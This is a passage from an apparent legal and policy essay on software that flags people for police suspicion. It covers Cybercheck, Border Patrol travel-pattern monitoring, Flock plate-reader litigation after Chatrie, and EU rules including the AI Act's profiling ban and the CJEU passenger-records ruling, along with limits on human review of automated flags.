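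The court excluded the Cybercheck evidence, but only after Holley had been jailed. His first trial ended without a verdict in April 2025, and a second jury acquitted him on 18 March 2026. He had spent more than two years in jail, according to *Edward Holley speaks out after acquittal in Megan McDonald murder retrial* (Gomez, 2026). *Not guilty verdict* (Nandy, 2026) reported that some jurors thought he might have committed the murder but saw "a lot of holes" in the case. The acquittal therefore doesn't establish whether Cybercheck pointed to the wrong man. It is also unclear whether police would have arrested him without the Cybercheck report.

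Some of Cybercheck's leads may have been right, but even a correct lead was of little use to police without the reasons for it. Aurora's police department considered Cybercheck "beneficial" in two of five cases, though it made no arrests as a result. In Illinois, a sergeant looking for an abducted girl, Kayla Unbehaun, received a report placing her and her mother in Oregon. Wired counts this among the apparently accurate results, but the report contained no evidence he could show a judge, so he couldn't use it to get a search warrant. A shop worker in North Carolina eventually recognised the mother from a Netflix programme.

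### Drivers with suspicious journeys

Cybercheck's customers usually had a crime to solve and often a suspect, whereas the U.S. Border Patrol starts by monitoring traffic. A November 2025 Associated Press investigation, carried in PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025), described a secretive programme that monitors millions of drivers across the country. Cameras record number plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Officers have stopped and searched people as a result, and arrested some of them.

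The Border Patrol hid some of its license plate cameras in ordinary traffic equipment. It could also use plate records from other police forces and private companies, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025). CBS News' *Border Patrol quietly monitoring U.S. drivers* reported that federal agents may pass a flag to local police, who then stop the driver for a reason such as speeding or failing to signal. In his *Letter to CBP on LPRs*, Senator Edward Markey asked the agency for details and objected to what he called "pretextual" stops.

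Alek Schott, a Houston-area driver in the AP's investigation, had made an overnight business trip to a town nearer the Mexican border. A sheriff's deputy stopped him on the way home, supposedly for drifting over a lane marking. Officers searched his car for more than an hour and found nothing. He sued and learned through the case that law enforcement had been following his journey. Without the lawsuit, he could reasonably have believed the stop was about his driving.

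The same kind of flag can lead to a real offender. In Westchester County, New York, police software searched a database of 1.6 billion plate records and flagged David Zayas's car. He had made nine trips from Massachusetts to parts of New York on routes that police associated with drug trafficking. Officers stopped him in March 2022 and found crack cocaine, a pistol and $34,000 in cash, according to a 2023 Forbes report.

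Zayas and Schott each made a trip that resembled a smuggler's, but only one of them was a smuggler. Judging the software would require knowing how many other drivers it flagged and what officers found in their cars. As the earlier example of a million drivers shows, software can lead to a few impressive seizures and still have a poor hit rate.

Immigration officers also use software to decide where to look for people. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media described a Palantir tool that shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a score for how likely each person's address is to be current. A mistake can affect someone the software never assessed, because officers with an outdated address will knock on the new occupant's door.

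### A system whose alerts someone counted

ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire, flags locations rather than people, but it is a useful comparison because Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined the outcomes of its alerts. Between January 2020 and May 2021, Chicago police received 50,176 alerts of probable gunshots and recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%.

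The other 91% may include real gunfire, because a gunman can leave before police arrive and officers may not find the spent cartridges. Some of the police records also gave no outcome. The 9.1% is therefore a poor measure of how well the microphones recognise a gunshot, which is what the company's accuracy claims concern, but a much better measure of what officers can expect to find on arrival.

An alert is less helpful to an officer deciding whom to stop. If ten people are nearby and nothing distinguishes them, that 9.1% chance comes to about 0.9% each. Chicago police recorded an investigatory stop directly linked to an alert in 1,056 cases, about 2% of the total. The inspector general also found that some officers cited an area's history of frequent alerts as part of their reason for a stop, so a person could attract suspicion because of alerts caused by other people or by fireworks.

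In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a police officer's stop of a car in Peoria, Illinois, after an alert from the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter. The car was leaving the area minutes after the shots. The court also relied on emergency calls about the shooting, the late hour and the lack of other traffic. It did not treat the alert alone as enough reason to stop whoever was nearby.

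### Mistakes that nobody hears about

There is no count like Chicago's for geofence warrants, Cybercheck or the Border Patrol's algorithm. The Innocence Project acknowledges that nobody knows how many wrongful arrests have followed geofence warrants, partly because courts often seal the warrants. Google received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020. The few known mistakes among so many warrants could mean that serious errors are rare or that most stay hidden.

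Each mistake came to light because the suspect had something that many suspects would not. Molina had a friend who took an Uber one minute before the murder. McCoy got an email from Google and had a lawyer who acted on it. Someone asleep at home alone would have had no receipt to show, and someone without a lawyer might have ignored the email.

Court cases are also a poor sample of Cybercheck's work. Wired found 13 cases in which prosecutors intended to use Cybercheck reports at trial, while Mosher had claimed roughly 24,000 searches by late 2022. Many of the other searches may have produced nothing, or a lead that detectives quickly dropped. Some may have led an officer to look harder at an innocent person without ever appearing in a court file. When a suspect pleads guilty, the report may go unexamined.

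Successes are just as hard to count, because prosecutors have no reason to publicise a tower dump that only helped them rule someone out, and police may keep quiet about a method they want to use again.

Travel-pattern flags are the hardest to trace. A driver's lawyer may discover the flag while preparing a defence if officers searched the car and found drugs. When officers find nothing, they let the driver go, and the only record may be a warning for failing to signal.

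## Whether rulings about searches reach inferences drawn from data already held

The Virginia detectives in *Chatrie* had to make Google hand over its users' locations. The Border Patrol's algorithm works on plate records the agency and its partners have already collected, so it can flag a driver without anyone demanding data from a phone company or Google. The U.S. Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they "access" historical phone locations. That rule is about obtaining data, whereas an AI system may infer suspicion from data the state already holds, buys or gathers in public.

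### Whether an inference can be a search

Courts don't usually treat drawing an inference from information the police already hold as a search. A detective who rereads two old files and notices that they point to the same man doesn't need a warrant, even if his conclusion reveals something private. An algorithm that reads the same files would seem to do the same thing faster.

Under Supreme Court precedent, police can't excuse a search by pointing out that they had to draw inferences from what they collected. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents aimed a thermal imager at a house and inferred from the heat that someone was growing marijuana under lamps. The dissenters thought that an inference from heat outside the walls was not a search. The majority rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search", and the Court repeated the phrase in *Carpenter*. But in both cases, police had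 first obtained new information. Neither decision held that drawing a conclusion from records police already lawfully hold is a search.

How the government may later use data can still affect whether a court upholds its collection. Alito noted in his *Chatrie* dissent that the Court had upheld a DNA collection scheme in Maryland v. King (2013) partly because a state statute regulated how officials could use the records. A court could similarly ask whether a city may build a database of drivers' movements with no limits on how software queries it. It would reach that question only if it first decided that building or consulting the database was a search.

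### Phone locations for sale

An agency that buys phone locations from a data broker may learn at least as much as it would from a geofence warrant, without a judge's approval. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that *Chatrie* doesn't resolve how the Fourth Amendment applies to such purchases, and suggests that it may not apply unless the law changes dramatically.

The government's best argument is that it doesn't force anyone to hand over the records. The broker agrees to sell them, and a private company could buy the same ones. Kagan's introduction describes police as intruding on privacy when they "demand the information", which a buyer does not do. Both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* involved legal orders, so a lower court could easily limit them to compelled disclosure.

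Kagan's holding, however, uses the broader word "access", and her reasons mostly concern what the records reveal. A visit to a psychiatrist is just as private if police pay to learn about it. If, as she held, a user keeps his privacy interest after giving his data to Google, it would be odd if a company could end that interest by selling the data. Her reasons are better read as covering data that police buy, but that reading would still extend the ruling to a situation the Court did not consider.

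Gorsuch's property test could help phone users here, because it could treat a company holding their data like a valet, who may park a car but not sell it. Users of an app whose terms allow resale have a weaker claim than Chatrie had, so protection might depend on terms that few people read.

Whether agencies need a warrant to buy data matters for AI. If they don't, an agency could buy a city's phone records once and treat every later scan as an inference from data it already holds.

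### Norfolk and the Flock cameras

Norfolk, Virginia, has 176 number-plate cameras from Flock Safety, the leading American supplier. Police can search the photographs for 21 days, according to WHRO (2026). Two residents sued the city, arguing that the network tracks their daily movements without a warrant. The Institute for Justice (2025), which represents the residents, reported that a federal judge let the case proceed in 2025, writing that a reasonable person could believe the system violated society's expectations of privacy.

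In January 2026 the court ruled for the city. It found that the cameras did not capture the whole of anyone's movements (Policing Project, *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*), but warned that further expansion could "tip" the balance (Institute for Justice, *Federal Court Upholds Norfolk's 176 Flock Cameras as Constitutional*, 2026). The residents appealed to the Fourth Circuit. Unlike the trial court, the appeal judges will have *Chatrie* to guide them (WV MetroNews, *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?*, 2026).

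The city's best argument is that anyone on the pavement can see a passing car. In *Knotts*, the beeper case, the Supreme Court said that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from place to place. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because a phone also goes into homes and doctors' offices. That reason doesn't apply to number plates, which stay on the road.

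The residents' supporters argue that the harm comes from combining sightings. ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* describes police collecting location points from people they don't suspect and adding them to interconnected databases. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argues that police can combine plate records with other data to infer people's identities. The full Fourth Circuit accepted a similar argument in 2021, when it held that Baltimore police conducted a search by using aerial photographs of the city. The photographs, taken from planes in daylight, showed people only as dots, but police could identify them by combining the images with other records. The planes could follow a dot from street to street for hours, though, while Norfolk's cameras record a car only when it passes one.

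### Three photographs or fifty

Most courts have sided with police on plate readers. The Fifth Circuit, the strictest federal appeals court on phone data, had banned geofence warrants outright. But in March 2026 it held that police did not conduct a search when they used a plate reader to locate a man later charged with possessing a machine gun (Fifth Circuit, 2026).

*Chatrie* has not settled the matter. Kerr wrote in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026) that *Chatrie* gave good reason to expect judges to rethink plate readers. But in *United States v. Riley*, the first later ruling he knew of, the judge held that there was no search. Police in California had obtained four photographs in each of two kidnapping investigations, and the judge found that these could not give a detailed log of the defendant's movements or reveal his personal associations.

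On 1 October 2026, Judge Sara Hill of Oklahoma reached the opposite result in United States v. Kyle. A deputy sheriff had searched Flock's national database for Melisa Kyle's car mainly because it had a California plate. The search returned more than 50 sightings in several states over a month. He stopped her, questioned her about her travels and found methamphetamine in the car. Accounts differ on whether he had seen a traffic violation before he first searched the database. *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) says he saw her change lanes without signalling. *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (Reason, 2026) says he had seen no violation when he entered "traffic violation" as the reason for his search.

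Hill suppressed the drugs. She accepted that cameras reveal less than phones do, but thought police needed a warrant to look back over a month of someone's travels. In response to the argument about public roads, she noted that people carry their phones in public too.

The next day, a California judge dismissed a state constitutional challenge to San Jose's cameras. In late November, Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him saying that a plate reader gives only a "snapshot" of a car on a public road and that courts "may not speculate" about what Flock might do in future. Hill's ruling binds no other court, and the government could still appeal, so *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) goes too far for now in treating recent cases as a sign that the cameras are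 unconstitutional.

### Which parts of *Chatrie* fit a camera network

Lawyers disagree about how far *Chatrie* reaches. The Just Security article calls it narrow and incremental, while Kerr, in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, calls it expansive. Different parts of Kagan's reasoning support different conclusions about cameras.

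Her argument about retrospective reach applies well to license plate databases. Police can choose a driver today and look up where the car was three weeks ago, which officers with a beeper could not do. They can also choose a place, such as a clinic or a protest, and look up which cars passed it. The Cato Institute (2016), a libertarian think tank, called this "pre-search", in which officials record everything first and decide later what to look for.

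Her point about an "all-encompassing database" fits less well. Location History recorded about 60 locations in two hours, more than the 50-odd sightings Hill counted in a month. But a sparse record can still reveal a routine, and the gaps shrink as cities add cameras. Flock operates about 120,000 of them nationwide, according to the Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*. In May 2025, authorities in Texas searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who they said had carried out her own abortion. The sheriff said they feared for her safety. A court could accept his explanation and still ask whether one officer should be able to search so widely without approval.

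The rule that a search is lawful or unlawful when it starts creates a problem for judges who decide whether a search occurred by counting photographs. Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn’t Enough* reports that in a Virginia case, United States v. Martin, a judge found no search because Flock had only three photographs of the defendant's vehicle from a 30-day period. The Oklahoma deputy also looked at about a month of records and found more than 50 sightings. Officers can't know beforehand how many photographs they will find. If the law must give the same answer either way, it has to depend on what the system could have shown them, given how many cameras it covers and how long it keeps the photographs. The Norfolk court's warning about expansion fits that approach better than counting one driver's photographs does.

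Counting also leaves out the other people whose data a search returns. *N.D.Ohio*, an excerpt from a later ruling in Ohio, notes that one Flock query in Martin's case returned 2,500 results, the maximum, most of which presumably showed other people's vehicles. The Ohio judge refused to suppress the plate evidence in his own case, but warned that it was "a qualitative leap forward" from most earlier cases and could be at risk without a warrant.

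Two of Kagan's other reasons don't apply to number plate cameras. Drivers don't use a plate database as a diary, so it is hard to call the records their own, and the cameras don't show which floor of a building someone visits. But drivers have a stronger case than Chatrie did that they have no choice about being recorded. Coin Center's *Flock is different* notes that people can leave a phone at home or turn off tracking, but the law requires them to display a number plate.

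Her opinion sets no standard for how reliable a flag must be. A court could require a warrant for every plate search and still let police use a program that is wrong 99 times in 100. The rule that a search is judged at its start helps a little because, as in *Di Re*, police can't justify stopping a flagged driver by pointing to the drugs they found afterwards.

### Scans that hide the innocent records

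Courts have disagreed about whether a program that checks everyone's records, but shows officers only the people it flags, has searched the others. Kerr's *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) identifies three ways to measure the size of such a search: by the database, by the filter's setting or by the filter's output. In *Smith*, the Mississippi robbery case, these would be 592 million accounts, everyone near the post office during one hour, and three phones.

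Like the number of photographs, the output is a poor measure because nobody knows it until the scan has run. Kerr favours the filter's setting, meaning what it is designed to expose to a person. On that view, police who ask a carrier only for phones that were near both of two robberies don't search phones that were near only one. Supporters can fairly say that no person learns what is in the records the computer rejects.

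Gorsuch's remark that making Google "rummage" through Chatrie's data was itself a search supports the opposite conclusion. He defined a search as looking through something in order to find something, which doesn't require a human reader. But he relied on the data being Chatrie's property and on the government forcing a company to examine it, and those facts may be missing in other cases. Police who scan their own photographs of license plates don't force anyone else to examine data, and the photographs probably don't belong to the drivers. His argument could therefore cover a scan of private Google accounts but not a scan of government files.

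The same disagreement affects keyword searches, in which police ask a search engine who looked up a phrase. The majority in *Chatrie* gave no direct answer about these searches. Gorsuch cited *People v. Seymour* (2023), in which Denver police had asked Google who searched for the address of a house before a fatal fire there. Colorado's highest court held that the defendant had a protected interest in his search history, but let prosecutors use the evidence under the good-faith exception.

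Police may also compare a scan to a sniff by a drug dog. In Illinois v. Caballes (2005), the Supreme Court held that a sniff during a lawful traffic stop was not a search, because it could reveal only contraband. Most flags reveal more than that. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) describes a hypothetical algorithm that flags someone for buying fertiliser and a large truck and emailing an address in Lebanon. A government agent then reads the person's bank records, purchases and contacts, and learns that he was asking an uncle how to expand his farm. The flag itself revealed lawful purchases and an overseas contact, and it led the agent to look at much more.

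AI makes it harder to judge a scan by what people see. A program could read a year of someone's journeys and tell an officer only that the person probably attends a particular mosque. The officer would learn something very private without seeing any of the journeys. Kerr's approach can deal with this if courts count the program's conclusion as information the scan exposes. An inference from protected phone records could then be part of a search. A conclusion drawn from records the state already lawfully holds would remain much harder to challenge.

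### When there is no evidence to exclude

Even if courts decide that a scan is a search, prosecutors may still be able to use the evidence it produced. Timothy Carpenter won in the Supreme Court and then lost under the good-faith exception. That exception usually covers officers who relied on a warrant, and the deputy who searched for Kyle's car had none. But in Davis v. United States (2011), the Supreme Court also applied it to officers who had followed binding precedent. Police in Texas could therefore cite the Fifth Circuit's plate-reader ruling, even if the Supreme Court later disagreed with it.

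Courts can also admit evidence that police found because of a database error. In Herring v. United States (2009), an Alabama county's computer wrongly listed an active warrant for Bennie Herring. Officers arrested him and found methamphetamine and a pistol. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the record-keeping error was an isolated act of carelessness. A court could treat a mistaken software flag similarly. But the Court said that recklessness in maintaining a warrant system might justify excluding evidence, so a defendant would have a better argument if he could show that police knew most of their flags were wrong. He would need error rates to prove it, and few agencies publish them.

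Excluding evidence also does not repair the harm of a mistaken arrest or stop that produces no evidence to exclude. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of a book by Kerr, begins with Randal Reid, whom police arrested on a Georgia highway for purse thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited, after facial-recognition software wrongly matched him to security footage. The Reason Foundation article mentions a driver whom officers held at gunpoint because a camera had misread her number plate.

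In immigration and other civil cases, courts might not exclude illegally obtained evidence. The Supreme Court held in INS v. Lopez-Mendoza (1984) that the exclusionary rule generally does not apply in deportation hearings, though it left open an exception for egregious violations. In United States v. Janis (1976), it let federal tax officials use evidence that Los Angeles police had seized under a defective warrant. Immigration officers can therefore act on a flag with less risk of losing their case. According to the Reason Foundation article, federal immigration officers have gained informal access to camera networks despite state laws forbidding it.

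A lawsuit like the one in Norfolk avoids some of these problems. Its plaintiffs can sue without being charged with a crime, and they are asking a court to restrict the whole system. But they knew about the cameras on their streets, whereas a driver may never learn that software led police to stop her. Even if she finds out, an officer generally owes damages only if he broke a rule that was already clearly established. As long as courts disagree about plate readers, few drivers could show that such a rule existed.

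Cities can act sooner. Tokson reports that more than 80 have cancelled or declined to renew contracts for license plate readers, although police may still buy data or scan records they already have.

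## Existing rules for software that flags people, and what each view would add

A judge who decides that scanning number plates is not a search need not ask whether the resulting flag was reliable. Legislators can regulate the flag directly. The European Union has done so in some detail, with rules that apply to the prediction even if police collected the data lawfully. American rules mostly control how police obtain location data and how long they keep it.

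### The EU's ban on predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bars companies from selling and police from using AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's traits. Recital 42, part of the Act's preamble, bases the ban on the presumption of innocence. Under the recital, traits such as nationality, place of residence, level of debt and type of car can't justify judging someone without a reasonable suspicion based on verifiable facts.

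In EU law, profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, including their "location or movements". Software that scores a driver on her journeys is therefore profiling her. Whether the AI Act's ban on using profiling to predict crime applies depends largely on the word "solely". Under the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, police can't escape the ban by adding a token fact to the profile, because any other element must be "real, substantial and meaningful".

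Two of the Commission's examples closely resemble the travel-pattern flag. In one, a tax authority runs every taxpayer's return through software that looks for criminal offences, using a profile built from details such as dual nationality and number of children. The Commission thinks the ban would normally apply, because nobody has a reasonable suspicion about any particular taxpayer. This example is nearly the same as Henderson's example of the prosecutor and the bank. In the other, police ask a company to search bank transactions, communications and location data for possible human traffickers. The Commission says only that this could be prohibited, if all the conditions are met.

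The Act makes an exception for AI that supports a human assessment "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". For example, if police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because the two discussed buying guns in online chat groups, officers may use software that combines the suspects' number-plate records with predictions about places. Because the assessment must "already" rest on such facts, police who have only a flag can't use this exception by having an officer review it afterwards.

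In another example, the Commission would allow software that picks out someone in a crowd who seems about to commit a crime, even though nobody suspected them before, provided a human meaningfully checks the result. Its reason is that the software responds to what the person is actually doing. A police force could make the same argument about driving, since six overnight trips between the same two cities are also behaviour. That argument looks weak, because threatening someone in a crowd is directly connected to a crime and driving at night is not, but the guidelines don't rule it out.

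The ban concerns crimes that people might commit or might be committing now. A program that ranked the phones near the Midlothian robbery would be used to find who committed a past crime, so the ban probably doesn't cover it. The ban is also limited to criminal offences, so an agency may still use AI to predict petty traffic offences or irregular tax filings in an administrative investigation, even if the investigation happens to turn up evidence of a crime.

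### Flagging a road and flagging a driver

The ban generally doesn't cover predictions about places. Police may use AI to forecast which districts will have burglaries, or to locate gunshots as ShotSpotter does. But the ban can apply once the software uses a place's score to assess a person, for example by rating someone a likely offender partly because he lives in a high-crime district.

An agency defending travel-pattern flags would probably cite the part of *Recital 42* that lets customs authorities predict where drugs are "on the basis of known trafficking routes", and could argue that its software looks for drugs, not criminals. That argument works for a prediction about a stretch of road or a shipping container, but a prediction about one private car is hard to separate from a prediction about its driver. In its examples of how to classify AI used by police, the European Commission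 says that a plate reader looking for a specific vehicle does not involve profiling, but warns of the risks if the data later lets someone reconstruct individuals' travel patterns, which the travel-pattern software has to do.

No court has to accept the Commission's reading. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but a year later no authority had announced any enforcement action under it or the Act's other bans, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

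### Duties for police systems that escape the ban

The Act classes many of the remaining police systems as *high-risk*, meaning they are legal but subject to extra duties. The category includes software used to profile people while detecting or investigating crimes. A system remains high-risk even if an officer makes the final decision, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's account of the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026.

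The most relevant duty is in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight. A developer must design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output and override it. For certain biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule would not cover a flag based on travel patterns, and national law may exempt police from it even for biometric matches.

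Police don't yet have to comply with any of this. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date for these systems as 2 December 2027.

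Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, an older EU law on police use of personal data, already requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they harm someone's legal position or significantly affect them. A state may make exceptions by law, but it must provide safeguards, at least the right to have a person intervene.

The article would cover a system that automatically froze a suspect's bank account. It would be less help to a driver stopped by an officer who had read a flag, because the agency could say that the officer made the decision. In *SCHUFA*, a ruling on credit scores, the EU's top court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision under general data-protection law, even if a different organisation takes the final step. A court could apply the same reasoning to police who stop nearly everyone the software flags. To prove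 that police do this, a driver would need records of how often officers ignored a flag.

### The EU court's ruling on airline passengers

The court ruling that deals most closely with automated suspicion is *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send the booking records of everyone flying into or out of the EU to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares the records with lists of wanted people and objects, and with criteria meant to pick out terrorists and serious criminals. Like a travel-pattern flag, this comparison is meant to find people whom nobody suspected before.

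The court called this surveillance "continuous, untargeted and systematic" and a serious interference with privacy. But it upheld the system for flights between the EU and other countries, reasoning that offenders could avoid detection if some groups of passengers were exempt. It was stricter about flights within the EU. A country may scan all of them only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat, for a limited period, and subject to review by a court or independent body. At other times it must choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports and have reasons for choosing them. Even then it may look only for terrorism and for serious crime connected, at least indirectly, with air travel.

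The ruling interprets a directive about air passengers, so it applies to roads only by analogy. If a court applied the same reasoning there, a permanent scan of every driver in a country would be hard to justify, though a scan at an external border would be easier.

#### Five wrong matches in six

The court had error figures, which American judges in location cases have mostly lacked. In 2018 and 2019, human review found that at least five of every six people the software identified were incorrect matches. The software was therefore right about at most 17% of the people it identified. That upper limit is nearly 19 times the 0.9% precision of the travel-pattern flag in the earlier example of a million drivers.

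*CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*, from EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, attributes the errors to the low base rate of offenders among passengers. That probably explains the errors from the criteria, but the 17% figure also includes watch-list matches. Someone who matches a watch list may be the wanted person or may just share a name. A match with the criteria alone may be much less reliable than the combined figure suggests.

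The court did not think this many errors made the system unsuitable, because the software had also found passengers who posed a risk. But it said the system's suitability "essentially depends" on people properly checking the matches. The court set no minimum precision, so on that reasoning a precision of 0.9% might also be lawful if the checks were good enough.

#### Criteria that nobody changes during the search

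The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The court concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the criteria's weights, without human intervention or review. It added that with opaque AI it might be impossible to find out why a program matched someone. Reviewers would then have little to check, and the passenger would struggle to challenge the match in court.

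Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, reads this as, in practice, a ban on machine learning. The wording does leave a little room for a developer to train a model, have people review it and then freeze it so that it does not change itself while in use. The model would still have to meet the court's concern about opacity, and a frozen model with 100 interacting variables could be as hard to understand as one that kept learning.

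The court also set requirements for the content of the criteria:

- They must aim at people whom officials might reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime.
- They must allow for innocent circumstances as well as incriminating ones.
- They must not put people at a particular disadvantage because of characteristics such as race or religion, even if the wording is neutral.
- Officials must review them regularly and use what they learn to reduce false matches.

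The requirement to consider innocent circumstances could greatly affect a travel-pattern flag. Software that counted overnight trips along a smuggling route would also have to check, for example, whether the car belonged to a delivery company or made the same trip every week. As Rich pointed out, a program can't account for facts missing from its data.

#### What the reviewers must do

A person in the passenger unit must check every match. If the reviewer finds nothing to support a reasonable suspicion, or has reason to think the result is discriminatory, the unit may not pass the match on to the police. Member states must give reviewers clear, objective standards, and the unit must document its checks. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result where applicable.

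A passenger need not see the criteria during the administrative process, but she must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If she goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program operates, and she must be able to as well unless state security is at risk. The drivers the Border Patrol flagged had no comparable protection.

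### American statutes and federal guidance

Some American states have addressed parts of the problem. A 2023 Utah law requires a warrant for a geofence search and makes police warn the judge, in set wording, that some of the devices may belong to people uninvolved in the crime. The company must first hand over anonymous data. To learn who owns a device, police must show probable cause that the device was involved in a crime. This is much like the staged approval Justice Jackson wanted in *Chatrie*, but it applies when police ask for phone data, not when they scan their own license plate records.

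Montana passed a law in 2025 that restricts agencies from buying location data they would otherwise need a warrant or subpoena to get. In 2024 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a similar federal bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate did not vote on it that session. Laws like these would prevent some scans by keeping police from getting the data, but they set no standard for what police may conclude from data they have.

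Virginia came closer to doing so in its 2025 law on plate readers. An alert alone does not give an officer reasonable suspicion to stop a car. The officer must either find a separate reason or confirm that the car matches the one in the database that triggered the alert. Confirmation is a sensible check for stolen cars, since the alert may have come from a misread plate. It doesn't help when the alert is based on a travel pattern, because confirming that the software flagged the right car doesn't show whether its driver is a trafficker.

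New Hampshire has a simpler rule that generally requires police to delete a license plate record within three minutes unless it produces a match that leads to further action. This lets police look for stolen cars without building up the months of records that a travel-pattern program needs.

State laws of this kind don't generally control federal agents. The most relevant guidance for them was M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defined AI as "high-impact" if its output was a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to meet minimum practices for such systems, including testing them before use, assessing their impact, monitoring them, training the people who oversee them and giving those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had to stop using systems that did not comply, unless a senior official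 granted a waiver.

As written, these practices suit a travel-pattern flag well, but an agency could avoid them by arguing that the flag was not a principal basis for the stop because the officer saw the driver fail to signal. A right to appeal also does little for someone who doesn't know that software led to the stop. And the memorandum required testing without setting a maximum error rate, so an agency could measure a precision of 0.9%, record it and keep using the software.

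### Whether a reviewer corrects the flag or repeats it

Nearly all these rules rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. The passenger figures are some evidence that this can work, because reviewers rejected at least five matches in six rather than approving whatever the software gave them. But the figures don't show how many of the remaining matches were correct, or how many offenders the reviewers cleared.

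A similar rejection rate would not make the travel-pattern flag reliable. If reviewers cleared five in six of the 10,089 flagged drivers but none of the 90 traffickers among them, about 1,680 drivers would remain, and only 5.4% of them would be traffickers. To reach a hit rate of one in three while keeping all 90, reviewers could leave no more than 180 of the 9,999 innocent drivers flagged, so they would have to correctly clear more than 98% of them.

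How well reviewers could do that depends on what else they know. A reviewer who sees only the journeys that triggered the flag cannot tell a night-shift nurse from a trafficker. One who looks up the driver's job, bank records or phone contacts could tell them apart more easily, but would have to examine the private lives of thousands of innocent people. Many corrections may be easier in the passenger system, because a reviewer can compare a passenger's date of birth with the one on a watch list.

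An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives further reason for doubt. In it, 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

The participants were not police officers, and the experiment tested unequal treatment of groups rather than mistakes about individuals, so it is weaker evidence on whether an officer would notice that a flagged driver is innocent. It raises more doubt about whether reviewers can catch discriminatory results, as the EU court requires. A reviewer who sees one passenger at a time may be unable to notice that the software flags one nationality too often, but someone who compares the totals could.

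Telling reviewers about automation bias may not help much either, according to the research review that the Innocence Project cited. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and working conditions cause the bias. An officer who has two minutes per flag and has to explain rejections to a supervisor will probably approve more flags, however much he knows about the bias.

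Reviewers can also dismiss flags too readily. If 99 flags in 100 are false, a reviewer who clears every one will nearly always be right, and may stop looking carefully before a real trafficker is flagged.

An agency could find out which of these is happening by mixing in some drivers the software had not flagged, without telling reviewers which ones. If reviewers approved those drivers about as often as the flagged ones, either their review or the flag would be contributing very little. The agency could also have reviewers record their opinion of a driver's journeys before they see the score. Neither the AI Act's article on oversight nor Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires such a test.

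### The travel-pattern flag under each view

The four views would lead to quite different rules for the same software.

| View | Running the scan | Stopping a flagged driver | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search may begin with everyone nearby | Forbidden if it uses protected data | Forbidden if the flag came from such a scan | New Hampshire's deletion rule, in effect |
| A narrow warrant, approved step by step | Allowed if a judge approves fixed criteria and limits | Only after further approval | Utah's warrants for phone data |
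| Suspicion needs a reason about the individual | Allowed as a source of leads | Only with an explanation specific to the driver | The EU passenger ruling |
| Measured error rates should decide | Allowed for testing | Forbidden at 0.9% | None with a set limit |

Under the first view, the scan itself is wrong, whether or not it flags anyone. The EU court rejected this view for flights between the EU and other countries, allowing software to search every passenger's records. It came closer to accepting it for flights within the EU, although a terrorist threat can justify scanning those passengers too. In America, how far the view would apply depends on whether courts come to treat a driver's license plate history as protected data, which most so far have not done.

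Someone who favours staged warrants would ask who approved the criteria, and how far officers could go before returning to that person. The EU ruling requires fixed criteria, but the passenger unit itself, not a judge, makes the first check on a match. After six months, officials need approval from a court or another national authority to see the full versions of records that the unit has partly masked. A judge who applied the staged-warrant view to drivers could limit the scan to one border road for one week and require a second order before police learn names. But she couldn't use this view to decide what hit rate would be too low.

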